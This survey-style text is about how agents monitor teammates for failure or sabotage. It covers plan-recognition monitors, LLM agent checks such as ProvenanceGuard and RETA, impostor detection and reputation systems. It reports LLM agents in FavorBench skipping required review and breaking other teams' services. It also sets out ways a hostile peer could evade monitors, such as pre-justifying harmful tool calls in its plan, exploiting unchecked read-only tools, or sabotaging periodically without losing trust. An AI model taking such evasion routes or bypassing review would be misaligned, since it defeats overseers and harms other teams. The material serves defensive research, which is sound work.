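An observer that can follow a peer's work in progress can check it before the task is finished. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, developed a way to do this after their simulated helicopter pilots failed repeatedly. In one mission, three helicopters were to fly to a way-point, where two attackers would land while a scout flew ahead. One attacker's sensor missed the way-point, so that attacker flew on with the scout. In another mission, an attacker missed a radio message and stayed behind indefinitely. The agents noticed none of the failures that Kaminka and Tambe collected, although people watching usually spotted them quickly. In more than 30 per cent of the reported failures, agents had broken a relationship that should have held between them, such as agreement on the current plan.

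In socially attentive monitoring, the observer has a library of the team's plans, with the conditions for starting and ending each one. It marks every plan that fits what a teammate is visibly doing, then compares the teammates' plans. If teammates who should be carrying out the same team plan are not, something has gone wrong.

The difficulty is that one action can fit several plans. The scout flies forward both on the way to the way-point and after reaching it. The observer therefore has several possible readings of what the team is doing, and Kaminka and Tambe rank them by coherence:

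coherence = number of agents / number of different plans.

For three agents, coherence is 3 if they all follow one plan and 1 if each follows a different one. Detection is sound if every alarm is real, and complete if no failure goes unnoticed. Kaminka and Tambe proved that an observer that always picks the most coherent reading of the agents' behavior is sound. If the team agrees, one possible reading is that everyone agrees, and no other reading is as coherent, so the observer picks it and raises no false alarm. An observer that always picks the least coherent reading is complete, because if the agents disagree, at least one possible reading shows disagreement, and the observer will pick that one or one that is no more coherent.

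They tried both readings on all eight combinations of helicopters that could miss the way-point, with one attacker as the observer. Six involved a real disagreement. The most coherent reading missed two of the six and gave no false alarms. The least coherent reading caught all six but gave false alarms in the two cases where the team agreed.

No fixed rule based on coherence alone can be both sound and complete. Suppose a teammate behaves identically under plans P₁ and P₂, and the observer is following P₁. The observer can't tell whether their plans are (P₁, P₁) or (P₁, P₂). A fixed rule always picks the same pair, so it either raises a false alarm when the plans match or misses the failure when they differ. The observer can avoid this by using both a rule that assumes agreement and one that assumes disagreement, and asking the teammate whenever the rules conflict. In the way-point example,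 it would have to ask in four of the eight cases.

Detection can be both sound and complete if the whole team does the monitoring. For any two team plans, at least one "key agent" must behave visibly differently under each, and everyone must watch the key agents. The true plan must also always be among those a monitor considers possible, and the team must not split into groups with different plans. In the two cases that the attacker missed, it could not tell which plan the scout was following. The scout could tell that the attackers' plan differed from its own, and would have raised the alarm.

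An alarm doesn't show who is at fault. An attacker with a broken sensor can detect a disagreement by watching the other attacker land, even though the mistake is its own. Kaminka and Tambe therefore add a diagnosis step. Since pilots land only after detecting the way-point, the attacker can infer that its teammate has detected it, and can then adopt that belief or discuss it. Without this step, an observer might blame a competent peer for the observer's own error. But diagnosis is less reliable than detection. In these experiments it failed whenever the observer had chosen the wrong interpretation, even if the alarm was correct.

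These guarantees are weaker against an adversary. Kaminka and Tambe prefer coherent interpretations because they expect agents to be trying to work together, but a saboteur isn't trying to do that, and its real plan is unlikely to be in the library. A team can also agree and still fail, as when all three helicopters miss the way-point and fly on together.

### Checking language-model agents

Language-model agents often have no such library of plans, but another model can read their task description and judge whether an action follows from it. *The Task Shield* (2024) presents an early check of this kind, which tests whether the instructions an agent handles contribute to the user's goals. This helps against attempts to compromise an agent, because an instruction planted in a web page usually has nothing to do with the task. But attackers who adapt to the check may get past it, according to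 the paper.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) shows that tests with a fixed set of attacks overstated the robustness of four types of defence. The paper's method, RETA, trains a model on varied attacks to reason explicitly about whether an action follows from the user's task. With RETA, fewer than 10 per cent of attacks succeeded, even though the attackers adapted to it.

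She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, focus on honest misunderstandings. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, examines each tool call, meaning a request to run a program such as one that sends money, before it takes effect. It blocks the call if it fails any of three checks:

- **The tool must suit the task.** If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a call that sends Daniel money fails.
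- **The details must be traceable.** A request for $300 fails because nothing in the context supports that amount. But if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, $1,700 passes.
- **The context must leave only one reasonable action.** If the user says only to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so it should ask. The checking model doesn't see the proposed action at this stage, which makes it less likely to rationalise the agent's choice.

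She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with two simpler methods on two sets of recorded runs. The runs from Agent-SafetyBench mostly involve vague requests, while those from WorkBench cover a wider range of office tasks. The figures are percentages, averaged over 11 models.

| Method | Agent-SafetyBench: misaligned runs missed | Agent-SafetyBench: aligned runs stopped | WorkBench: misaligned runs missed | WorkBench: successful runs stopped |
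| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask a model directly | 44.3 | 10.9 | 32.4 | 31.2 |
| All three checks in one prompt | 14.7 | 12.0 | 20.9 | 36.8 |
| ProvenanceGuard | 2.1 | 14.5 | 18.7 | 13.0 |

The choice of checking model strongly affects how many misaligned runs go undetected. On WorkBench, ProvenanceGuard missed 0.3 per cent of them with Gemini 3 Flash and 51.0 per cent with the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

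A detector with a low miss rate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are misaligned. At its Agent-SafetyBench rates, ProvenanceGuard would stop about 49 of them, along with about 138 of the 950 aligned runs, so only about one stop in four would be justified. The estimate is rough because the 14.5 per cent false-alarm rate comes from 34 aligned runs. This many false alarms may be acceptable if a stop only means asking the user a question, but a stop would be a poor basis for excluding a peer.

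A hostile peer could also exploit gaps in ProvenanceGuard. It doesn't check free-form content such as code, so a function that accepts expired reset links would pass. It relies on the agent to report which step it is working on, so the agent could justify a harmful action by first adding it to its plan. It skips read-only tools, which could include one that reads stored passwords. An observer also needs to see the tool calls to run such a check, and A2A keeps them hidden when a peer runs on another company's computers.

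### When following the description isn't enough

Task descriptions are never complete, and a good agent sometimes has to depart from them. A coding agent that finds a serious security hole in the payment files may be right to fix it at once, even though its role covers only the login files. The observer should ask why the peer departed from its task, but an explanation is weak evidence on its own, because a hostile peer can redescribe the task to make a harmful step seem part of it.

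A peer can also follow every instruction and still defeat the task's purpose. If the description asks for 20 tests, a tester can write 20 that pass whatever the code does. The tester has kept to its role, budget and deadline, so the observer will notice the problem only by checking whether the tests can catch a bug.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* shows that this can happen without hostile intent. In its main benchmark, FavorBench, two agents, Alice and Bob, have separate tasks in a shared code repository. Alice needs a change to a file that belongs to Bob. The rules require her to go through a reviewer, but the reviewer stops responding after two warm-up tasks. Bob has permission to edit the file, but his own task doesn't require him to. In the paper's terms, he does Alice a favour if he makes the change for her without a review.

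Each FavorBench run had ten tasks without a reviewer, and agents did at least one favour in 58.8 per cent of runs. The figure was 95 per cent in a second benchmark, adapted from CooperBench and based on real open-source projects. Half of the FavorBench tasks without a reviewer were traps, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service. On these tasks, 43.7 per cent of favours broke that service, although a safe alternative always existed. In one case, Bob raised a size limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service, when he could have added a separate limit for Alice's.

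| Model | FavorBench tasks with a favour (%) | CooperBench tasks with a favour (%) | Favours on trap tasks that did harm (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Luna | 67.2–70.2 | 56.0 | 25.0–49.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.8–60.4 | 46.5 | 52.3–70.3 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 34.0–43.2 | 87.5 | 42.5–75.2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29.0–29.2 | 89.0 | 0.0–1.4 |

The ranges cover two versions of the warm-up tasks. Harm was usually lower when the warm-up included traps, which let agents see the reviewer reject a harmful change. Claude did the fewest favours on FavorBench and the most on CooperBench, but its favours on trap tasks almost never caused harm. How often an agent bends the process by doing favours is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm it causes.

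An observer that checks only the permissions in the task description will miss the favour, because Bob owns the file. Checking whether Bob's own task required the change will catch every favour, including the harmless ones.

The same distinction matters when writing the rules. In tests with the GPT model, agents did favours on 86 per cent of tasks by default. Telling them to send requests only to the reviewer reduced this only to 61 per cent, because owners still saw the requests in the shared channel and volunteered. The share of trap-task favours that did harm hardly changed. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended favours, but Alice could not finish her work when there was no reviewer. In a separate comparison, a reviewer who stayed available throughout also ended favours, and the requesting agents' success rate rose from 54 to 93 per cent.

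Bob's help can be unsafe for the wider task, but labelling him adversarial would be wrong, and excluding him would remove a willing and competent peer. It may be better to show him the damage. In runs made up entirely of trap tasks, agents that were told exactly which of their edits had broken another team's service did favours in 87.0 per cent of tasks, up from 77.5 per cent, but the share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9 to 20.7 per cent.

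## Inferring a peer's aims from its actions

When a peer departs from the task description, an observer can narrow down the reasons by asking which aim would make the peer's actions a sensible choice. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, proposed a way to calculate this. In inverse planning, the observer reverses the usual order of planning, starting with what somebody did and working out their goal.

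Suppose a security test fails, and the coder can either fix the code or delete the test. The observer lists the aims the coder might have and estimates how well each option would serve each aim. It then assumes that the coder usually, but not always, picks the better option. The standard formula is

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q_g(s, a′)),

where Q_g(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s to an agent with goal g, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost never errs. Here are the results for β = 1 and some invented values.

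| The coder's aim | Value of fixing the code | Value of deleting the test | Chance of deleting the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A login that works (cooperative) | 3 | 1 | 12% |
| A low computing bill (uncooperative) | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| A hidden security hole (adversarial) | 0 | 2 | 88% |

If the observer thought the three aims equally likely beforehand and the coder deletes the test, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 7 per cent for the cooperative aim, 42 per cent for the uncooperative one and 51 per cent for the adversarial one. The deletion is strong evidence against a cooperative aim, but it hardly distinguishes an uncooperative aim from an adversarial one, because it serves both.

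The result also depends on how competent the observer thinks the coder is. In the table, an adversarial coder is 7.4 times as likely to delete the test as a cooperative one. If the cooperative coder is weak, with a β of 0.25, it deletes the test 38 per cent of the time, and the ratio falls to 2.3.

A lower β allows for random mistakes, but not for systematic ones. A coder that misreads a rule will make the same mistake every time the rule comes up, and the observer will count each repetition as further evidence of a bad aim. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the same formula and acknowledges this limit.

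One remedy is to infer what the peer believes as well as what it wants, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does. Each hypothesis pairs a goal with a set of beliefs. For example, the coder may want a working login but have deleted the test because it read a planted message saying the test was obsolete. The observer can consider that possibility, but it can't tell from the deletion alone whether the coder is misinformed or hostile. It would also need to know what the coder had read.

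### Telling helpers from hinderers

Some aims are about other agents. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, define helping and hindering by how much one agent values another's success. If agent j knows what agent i wants, j's reward is

R_j = ρ · E[R_i] − c,

where E[R_i] is the reward j expects i to get, c is the cost of j's own action, and ρ is the weight that j gives to i's reward. A helper has a positive ρ and a hinderer a negative one. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which reviews this model, an agent with a weight of zero is neutral.

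In these terms, a cooperative peer puts positive weight on the task's success, an adversarial peer puts negative weight on it, and an uncooperative peer puts little or no weight on it.

Ullman and colleagues tested the idea with animations of two agents in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of them. The large agent either wanted the flower or the tree for itself, or wanted to help or hinder the small agent. It could push the small agent and, in half of the 24 scenarios, move a boulder. Twenty adults watched each scenario at four different lengths and judged what the large agent wanted.

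The researchers compared these judgements with two models, one based on inverse planning and the other on ten visual cues, such as how far an agent had just moved and how close it was to each object. The inverse planning model matched people's judgements better on social goals, with correlations of 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering, against 0.67 and 0.66 for the cue-based model. The cue-based model did slightly better on the simple goals of reaching the flower or the tree.

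The cue model also transferred poorly. When the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, its correlation with people's judgements was only 0.42. Pushing someone towards the flower, clearing a path and stepping aside can all be help, though they look different. Similarly, an observer that has learned what sabotage looks like in one project may not recognise it in the next, whereas an observer using inverse planning can work out what sabotage would involve there.

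The effort of acting explains one of the few disagreements between people and the inverse planning model. In one scenario, the large agent pushed the small one a single step towards the flower and then went to the tree. People judged this to be help, but the model didn't classify it that way, because the small agent was so close to the flower that a helper could have saved effort by staying put. By the end of the full videos, people's judgements and the model's agreed on the most likely goal in 23 of 24 scenarios.

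These results show that the model's inferences are similar to people's, but not that it can find hidden aims. No agent in the animations was trying to mislead the viewer, and the model assumed that both agents knew the whole maze.

A weak helper may achieve no more than an indifferent bystander, so *PHASE* (2021) infers agents' strengths together with their goals and relationships. It also notes that once two agents are in contact, it is often unclear which goal the hinderer is blocking. The hindered agent's actions before the other one arrived may give a better clue. In the software team, the observer could likewise compare the tester's work before and after the coder started sending it requests.

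### Working out who is on whose side

When there are several peers, the observer may also need to know which of them are working together. A tester that approves a flawed function may have missed the flaw, or may be working with the coder to hide it.

*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) extended inverse planning to groups. In its game, three hunters move around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for one point. Catching a stag takes at least two hunters, who share 20 points. The game ends with the first catch, so a hunter that catches a hare ends everyone else's chance of a stag.

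The observer considers different ways the hunters might be grouped into teams. For hunters on the same team, it computes a joint plan, as if one mind controlled them all to maximize the total score. For a hunter outside the team, it computes the best response to what the others are likely to do. The observer uses these plans to predict how every hunter will move under each grouping, and updates its belief in the groupings as the hunters move.

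Shum and colleagues showed 37 people nine scenes and asked them at three points in each which pairs were cooperating. The algorithm's inferences closely matched their judgments. A single move was often enough to reveal a team, and could also reverse an earlier judgment. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one went after a hare instead.

In another scene, people recognised a team sooner than the algorithm did. The algorithm at first assigned equal probability to every grouping, and its judgements came closer to people's when the researchers gave cooperative groupings a higher prior. Such a prior probably suits most teams, but an observer that expects cooperation will need more evidence before it suspects anybody.

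One limit of the method is that the number of possible groupings grows very fast. There are 5 ways to divide three agents into teams, 15 for four agents and 115,975 for ten, even before considering how cleverly each agent plans. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't easily represent dislike or punishment. It handles a hunter that selfishly chases a hare well, but it has no natural way to represent one that would give up its own points to stop the others from scoring.

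### Matching behaviour to a library of types

Computing plans for every possible aim takes a lot of work, and the observer may not know how a peer plans. It can instead keep a library of types, each a complete set of rules for behaviour, and update its belief in each type by Bayes' rule. According to Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, an expert can write these types, the observer can learn them from earlier partners, or a program can generate them from the task.

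The main advantage of a library is speed. If the library contains the peer's true type or one similar enough, an agent can often identify it from a few of the peer's actions, whereas learning a new model from scratch can take many observations. Some methods also adjust parameters within a type, such as how far a robot can see, so that one type covers many slightly different agents.

Bayes' rule can mislead an observer when a peer fits none of the types in its library, because the rule still divides all of the observer's belief among those types. Suppose a saboteur joins a team whose observer knows only two types, both cooperative. Each of the saboteur's actions has a 2 per cent probability under type A and a 1 per cent probability under type B. After ten actions, the observer is 99.9 per cent sure that the saboteur is type A, even though type A predicted every action badly. To detect the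 mismatch, the observer would also have to check whether the most probable type predicts this peer about as well as it predicts genuine members of that type.

Approximate behavior types can be good enough in an honest team. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments with a chasing game in which an agent performed well without knowing its partners' true types, provided it knew similar ones. Another method in their survey adds a type when a new peer matches none of the existing ones. But a saboteur may act exactly as a cooperative agent would in 99 steps out of 100, so the most similar type in the library could well be a cooperative one.

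### Searching for one impostor

do Carmo Alves and colleagues developed Bayesian Adversary Estimation (BAE) to find a saboteur without a template. It is for teams that contain one "impostor", much like the hidden-role game Among Us. The impostor plans its moves to reduce the team's reward, while the other peers follow simpler rules. The observer doesn't need examples of past sabotage because it works out for itself which actions would hurt the team most.

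1. **Start.** The observer gives each peer the same probability of being the impostor, unless it has reason to do otherwise.
2. **Search.** The observer simulates many possible futures from the current situation, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Before each simulation, it draws one peer at random to play the impostor, and likelier suspects come up more often. In the simulation, the observer tries to raise the team's reward and the impostor tries to lower it. Both concentrate on promising moves but sometimes try neglected ones.
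3. **Extract the values.** The observer selects its own best action. It then looks up Q(a), the average reward that the team got in the simulations after the impostor responded with action a.
4. **Convert them into probabilities.** The lower the team's reward, the likelier an impostor is to choose the action: P(a | impostor) = (r_max − Q(a)) / Σ(r_max − Q(a′)), where r_max is the highest possible reward.
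5. **Update.** After seeing what each peer really did, the observer multiplies that peer's probability of being the impostor by the probability of its action from step 4. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and starts the next round with them.

In the paper's example there are three suspects, each with a probability of one third, and r_max is 1. The team can expect a reward of 0.891 if the impostor goes left and 0.321 if it goes right. The differences from r_max are 0.109 and 0.679, so an impostor would go left with probability 0.14 and right with probability 0.86. Peers 1 and 2 go left, and peer 3 goes right. Their probabilities of being the impostor become 0.12, 0.12 and 0.76. (The paper prints 0.13, 0.13 and 0.74 because it rounds along the way.)

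The strength of this evidence depends on a fairly arbitrary formula. In the accepted manuscript that Lancaster University hosts, do Carmo Alves and colleagues use 1 − Q(a)/ΣQ(a′) in step 4, which gives peer 3 a probability of only 0.58 for the same moves. Both formulas make harmful actions more probable for an impostor, but neither comes from data on how often impostors choose such actions. The two versions of the paper report the same experimental results.

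do Carmo Alves and colleagues tested BAE on the same kind of box-collecting task as OEATA-A, with 50 runs per setting. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true impostor. AGA and ABU are type-based methods.

| Setting | Chance level | BAE | AGA | ABU | OEATA-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 suspects, 1 box, small grid | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
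| 2 suspects, 5 boxes, larger grid | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 suspects, boxes one robot can lift | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 4 suspects, most boxes need several robots | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

OEATA-A stayed exactly at chance because it learns only from completed tasks, and this impostor completed none. OEATA-A was also slower, taking about 75 seconds per decision with four suspects, compared with 10 to 14 seconds for BAE.

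BAE beat chance in every setting, but its verdicts with four suspects were weak. An observer that removed a peer with a 0.35 probability of being the impostor would expect to be wrong about two times in three. The averages also don't show how often the true impostor was the top suspect. A method that always gave the impostor 0.31 and each of the other three suspects 0.23 would pick the right peer every time. A method that gave the impostor 0.93 in a third of runs and 0 in the rest would have the same average but pick the wrong peer in two thirds of runs.

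The comparison with AGA and ABU is not quite even. According to the paper, the observer using BAE knew how its ordinary teammates behaved. AGA and ABU had a template for the impostor, but their templates for ordinary robots matched none of those in the team. Their results therefore show what can happen when a library doesn't fit, and are weaker evidence of how they would perform with a good one.

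In a second experiment, do Carmo Alves and colleagues built BAE into AGA and ABU, so that the observer had to learn about its teammates while looking for the impostor, as it would have to with strangers. The observer gave the true impostor a probability of 0.56 to 0.58 with two suspects and 0.27 to 0.30 with four. In seven of the eight results, the margin of error included chance. BAE helped least in this experiment, which was the closest to real ad hoc teamwork.

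### What BAE leaves out

BAE assumes that the team has exactly one impostor. If it has none, BAE still divides a total probability of 1 among the cooperative peers. Suppose all three peers in the worked example are cooperative, and peer 3 goes right because it has seen a box there. BAE gives peer 3 a 0.76 probability of being the impostor. If the peers made the same choices three times with the same values, that probability would be 0.99.

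Two impostors cause the opposite problem. If peers 2 and 3 are both hostile and both go right, the observer assigns each a 0.46 probability of being hostile after one round, and never more than 0.5 if they keep going right. If it removes only peers above 0.5, it will never remove either of them.

BAE also ignores how likely a cooperative peer would be to take the same action. If peer i is the impostor, then all the others are cooperative, and the probability of what everybody did is

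P(aᵢ | impostor) · Π P(aⱼ | cooperative),

where the product runs over the other peers. Dividing this by the probability of the same actions in a fully cooperative team leaves the likelihood ratio for peer i, and so

P(i is the impostor | actions) ∝ P(i is the impostor) · P(aᵢ | impostor) / P(aᵢ | cooperative).

BAE uses only the numerator of that fraction. The table shows how much this matters by varying how often a cooperative peer would go right in the worked example. The last column also starts with a 50 per cent chance that the team has no impostor.

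| A cooperative peer would go right | Peer 3 is the impostor: BAE | With the full likelihood ratio | Also allowing for no impostor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of the time | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50% of the time | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 10% of the time | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

BAE gives the same answer in every row. In the top row, peer 3 did what almost any cooperative peer would do, perhaps because most of the boxes the peers can see are on the right. It should therefore be the least likely impostor, with a probability of 0.26 against 0.37 for each of the others, but BAE ranks it as the most likely. In the bottom row, the suspicion BAE assigns is too low. Its answer is right only if it is certain that there is one impostor and cooperative peers are equally likely to go either way.

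This problem doesn't always show up in experiments. If the other robots mostly do useful things, harmful actions are rare, so ignoring the denominator matters less. The method is most likely to go wrong with faulty peers, whose actions are both harmful and normal for them.

BAE also uses one table of values for all suspects, although going left can mean different things for robots in different places. When do Carmo Alves and colleagues tried a separate search for each suspect, they saw no significant improvement. They also found that BAE takes longer when there are too few actions to choose from, because impostors and honest robots then often make the same moves.

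An observer could learn the missing estimate from ordinary behaviour. *Anomalously acting agents* (2024) trains a neural network to estimate how probable a robot's action is in a swarm that spreads out to monitor an area, and treats very improbable actions as anomalous. On its own, this method has the opposite weakness to BAE, because it can also flag a robot that has a broken wheel or has found an unusually good solution. Combining its estimate with BAE's would give the observer a likelihood ratio.

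With enough recorded examples of both kinds of agent, a classifier can learn the distinction directly. The classifier in *Know Your Enemy* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2024) recognised adversarial opponents with about 98 per cent accuracy when it treated behaviour as a sequence over time. Acting on its classifications raised the win rate against those opponents by about 17 per cent. But an observer in a new team may have no recorded examples of adversaries like the one it faces.

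### Recognising strategies in repeated games

Researchers have begun to apply the same kind of inference to language-model agents, mostly in simple games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Over many rounds, a player's choices may reveal its strategy.

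Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognise four well-known strategies:

- always cooperate
- always defect
- tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move
- win-stay, lose-shift: keep the same move after a good result and change it after a bad one

The training data came from simulated players that followed these strategies, in some cases with a 5 per cent chance of making the wrong move. On the data with mistakes, the best classifier, a neural network that reads the moves in order, was correct about 94 per cent of the time. Simpler classifiers were nearly perfect on the data without mistakes but less accurate on the data with them.

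Huynh and colleagues then used the network to label games between language-model agents, keeping only labels with a probability above 0.9. The most common label was "win-stay, lose-shift" for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 per cent) and GPT-4o (34.1 per cent), "always cooperate" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7 per cent), and "tit-for-tat" for Mistral Large (29.9 per cent). The paper's conclusion describes Llama as frequently using "always defect", which doesn't match these figures. All four models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the results.

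The 94 per cent accuracy applies only to the simulated players, whose true strategies the researchers knew. Nobody knows the true strategy of a language-model agent, or whether it has one, so there is no accuracy figure for those labels. Even a probability above 0.9 doesn't show that a label is correct, because the library is incomplete and the network has to divide all the probability among its four strategies even when an agent follows none of them.

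Ten rounds may also be too few to tell the strategies apart. If both players cooperate throughout, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift all produce the same ten moves. Huynh and colleagues therefore added rules that assign every label that fits the moves. An observer that is also a player can better distinguish the strategies by defecting once and then cooperating again.

| Round | Observer | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
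| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

By round 5, all three patterns differ. But the observer has harmed a partner that had done nothing wrong, and a partner that never forgives would defect from then on. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that weigh this kind of risk against the value of the information before choosing an action. In a real project, the observer could use a gentler test, such as giving the coder a small task with a known answer.

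An observer's conclusions about a peer may not hold under other conditions. GPT-4o became more selfish when Huynh and colleagues made all the payoffs ten times smaller, while Mistral Large tended to defect more when payoffs were higher. Agents were also more likely to always defect when the instructions were in Arabic or Vietnamese than in the other languages tested. An agent's record in small English-language jobs is therefore only a rough guide to how it will act in large jobs or in other languages.

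Even a perfect strategy classifier could not distinguish a selfish agent from a hostile one in this game, because defecting both benefits the player and harms its partner. The observer would learn more from a situation in which harming the task also harms the peer. A selfish peer would then have no reason to harm the task, but an adversarial one might still do so.

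## Building trust from repeated dealings and verified identity

An observer that has worked with a peer before can use its own records to predict how the next job will go. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turned a count of past outcomes into an estimate of reliability, meaning the chance that the next dealing will go well:

reliability = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2),

where r is the number of good outcomes and s the number of bad ones. A stranger starts at 0.5, and a peer with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 0.8. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of the peer's true reliability is, given its record. The curve starts flat and narrows as the record grows, and the formula gives its average. The counts needn't be whole numbers. A half-satisfactory job can add 0.5 to each, and a large job can count for more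 than a small one.

The score predicts an agent's results but doesn't show what causes them, so a weak coder that fails one job in five gets the same score as a saboteur that ruins one in five.

### Forgetting old outcomes

As ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out, the basic model assumes that a peer's chance of success never changes. If the coder does 50 good jobs and then 5 bad ones, perhaps because an attacker has tampered with its memory, its score is still 51/57, or about 0.89.

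Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The observer multiplies the old r and s by this factor before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, the 50 good jobs count as 5.9 and the 5 bad ones as 4.1, so the score falls to about 0.57.

Forgetting has several drawbacks. With a factor of 0.9, r can never exceed 10, so no peer can score above 0.92, and the observer can hardly tell a peer with 1,000 good jobs from one with 50. Honest mistakes also lower a peer's score more. One failure drops a peer with a long, perfect record from 0.92 to 0.83, whereas without forgetting it would drop a peer with 50 good jobs from 0.98 to 0.96. The observer also forgets bad conduct as quickly as good. After 20 more good jobs, the coder's score is back to about 0.88, and its five failures together count as half a failure.

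### Using other agents' reports

An observer that has never worked with the coder can ask agents that have. If their reports are honest and independent, it can simply add up their good and bad outcomes. Otherwise, Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reporters with a good record of their own. If the observer has had R good and S bad dealings with the reporter, then r reported good outcomes count as

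r′ = 2 · R · r / [(S + 2) · (r + s + 2) + 2 · R],

and the bad ones shrink in the same proportion. Suppose the tester, with 8 good and 2 bad dealings, reports 10 good jobs by the coder. They count as 2.5, which gives the coder a score of 0.78 instead of 0.92. A report from a complete stranger counts for nothing.

Treating good work as a sign of honest reporting can mislead, because an excellent tester may still lie about a rival. *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005) presents TRAVOS, a system that checks the reports themselves.

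1. **Check its own record.** The observer calculates the peer's score from its own dealings, along with its confidence, which is the probability that the true reliability is within, say, 0.1 of the score. After four good and three bad outcomes, the confidence is only about 0.4. If it is too low, the observer asks for reports.
2. **Check the reporter.** The observer notes which band the report falls in, such as 0.8 to 1. It finds the reporter's earlier reports in that band and looks at how its own dealings with those peers turned out. From these outcomes it calculates ρ, the probability that peers described this way really belong in the band.
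3. **Shrink the report.** The observer moves the report's average towards 0.5, using adjusted average = 0.5 + ρ · (average − 0.5). It widens the report's spread in the same way, so that the report carries less weight.
4. **Combine.** The observer adds the adjusted reports to its own record.

Suppose the planner reports 50 good jobs by the coder and no bad ones. The observer has acted on ten equally favorable reports from the planner before, and nine of those dealings went well. Then ρ is about 0.68, and the report counts as roughly nine good jobs and one bad one. If only four of the ten had gone well, ρ would be about 0.002 and the report would have almost no effect. The adjustment shrinks very large reports the most, so a liar gains little by claiming thousands of dealings.

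Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta system that ignores reports far from the average, using a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 reporters. When half the reporters lied, TRAVOS made smaller errors as the observer gained experience with each reporter, while the other system did not learn from that experience. When all of them lied, both systems did worse than an observer that assumed 0.5 for every provider, though TRAVOS made smaller errors than the other system.

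Reports can therefore do more harm than good. In the market where half the reporters were liars, an observer that had dealt with each reporter only ten times sometimes made larger errors than one that ignored reports. This problem disappeared after 20 dealings with each reporter, but many agents in a newly formed team won't have 20 earlier reports to check.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, extend the idea to whole networks. They designed EigenTrust for file sharing, where hostile peers upload fake files. Each peer divides its trust among the peers that have served it well, in proportion to good minus bad downloads. Let cᵢⱼ be the share that peer i gives to peer j. The network then repeatedly updates everyone's trust score t:

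tⱼ ← (1 − a) · Σ cᵢⱼ · tᵢ + a · pⱼ,

where the sum runs over all peers i. A peer's opinion thus counts in proportion to the trust that others place in it. The term p gives some trust directly to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, and a sets how much.

The pre-trusted peers limit how much trust a colluding group can gain. Suppose honest peers give 5 per cent of their trust to such a group, whose members trust only one another. Without the p term (a = 0), trust flows into the group and never out, so the group eventually holds all of it. With a = 0.2, the group ends up with about 17 per cent. This protection fails if a pre-trusted peer belongs to the group.

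Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks in which up to 70 per cent of peers were malicious. When these peers acted independently, EigenTrust kept fake files to around 10 per cent of downloads. About 5 per cent of downloads would have been bad even without malicious peers, because honest users make mistakes.

EigenTrust's scores only rank peers against one another, so the top peer in a poor network may still be mediocre. A score of zero can mean either that a peer has cheated or that nobody has dealt with it yet. To give newcomers a chance, the simulated peers chose a source with a score of zero in 10 per cent of cases.

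### Ways to cheat a reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. The men had combined false reports with a switch from good to bad conduct, two of the standard ways to cheat a reputation system.

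A peer can alternate good and bad conduct without losing an observer's trust. Suppose the observer works only with peers that score at least 0.7, and uses a forgetting factor of 0.9. A coder with a long record can sabotage every fifth job indefinitely without its score ever falling below 0.71. The observer can respond by forgetting bad outcomes more slowly than good ones. If the factor for bad outcomes is 0.98, the same coder drops to about 0.43 after each sabotage. But this also lowers the scores of honest peers, and one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time would average only about 0.75.

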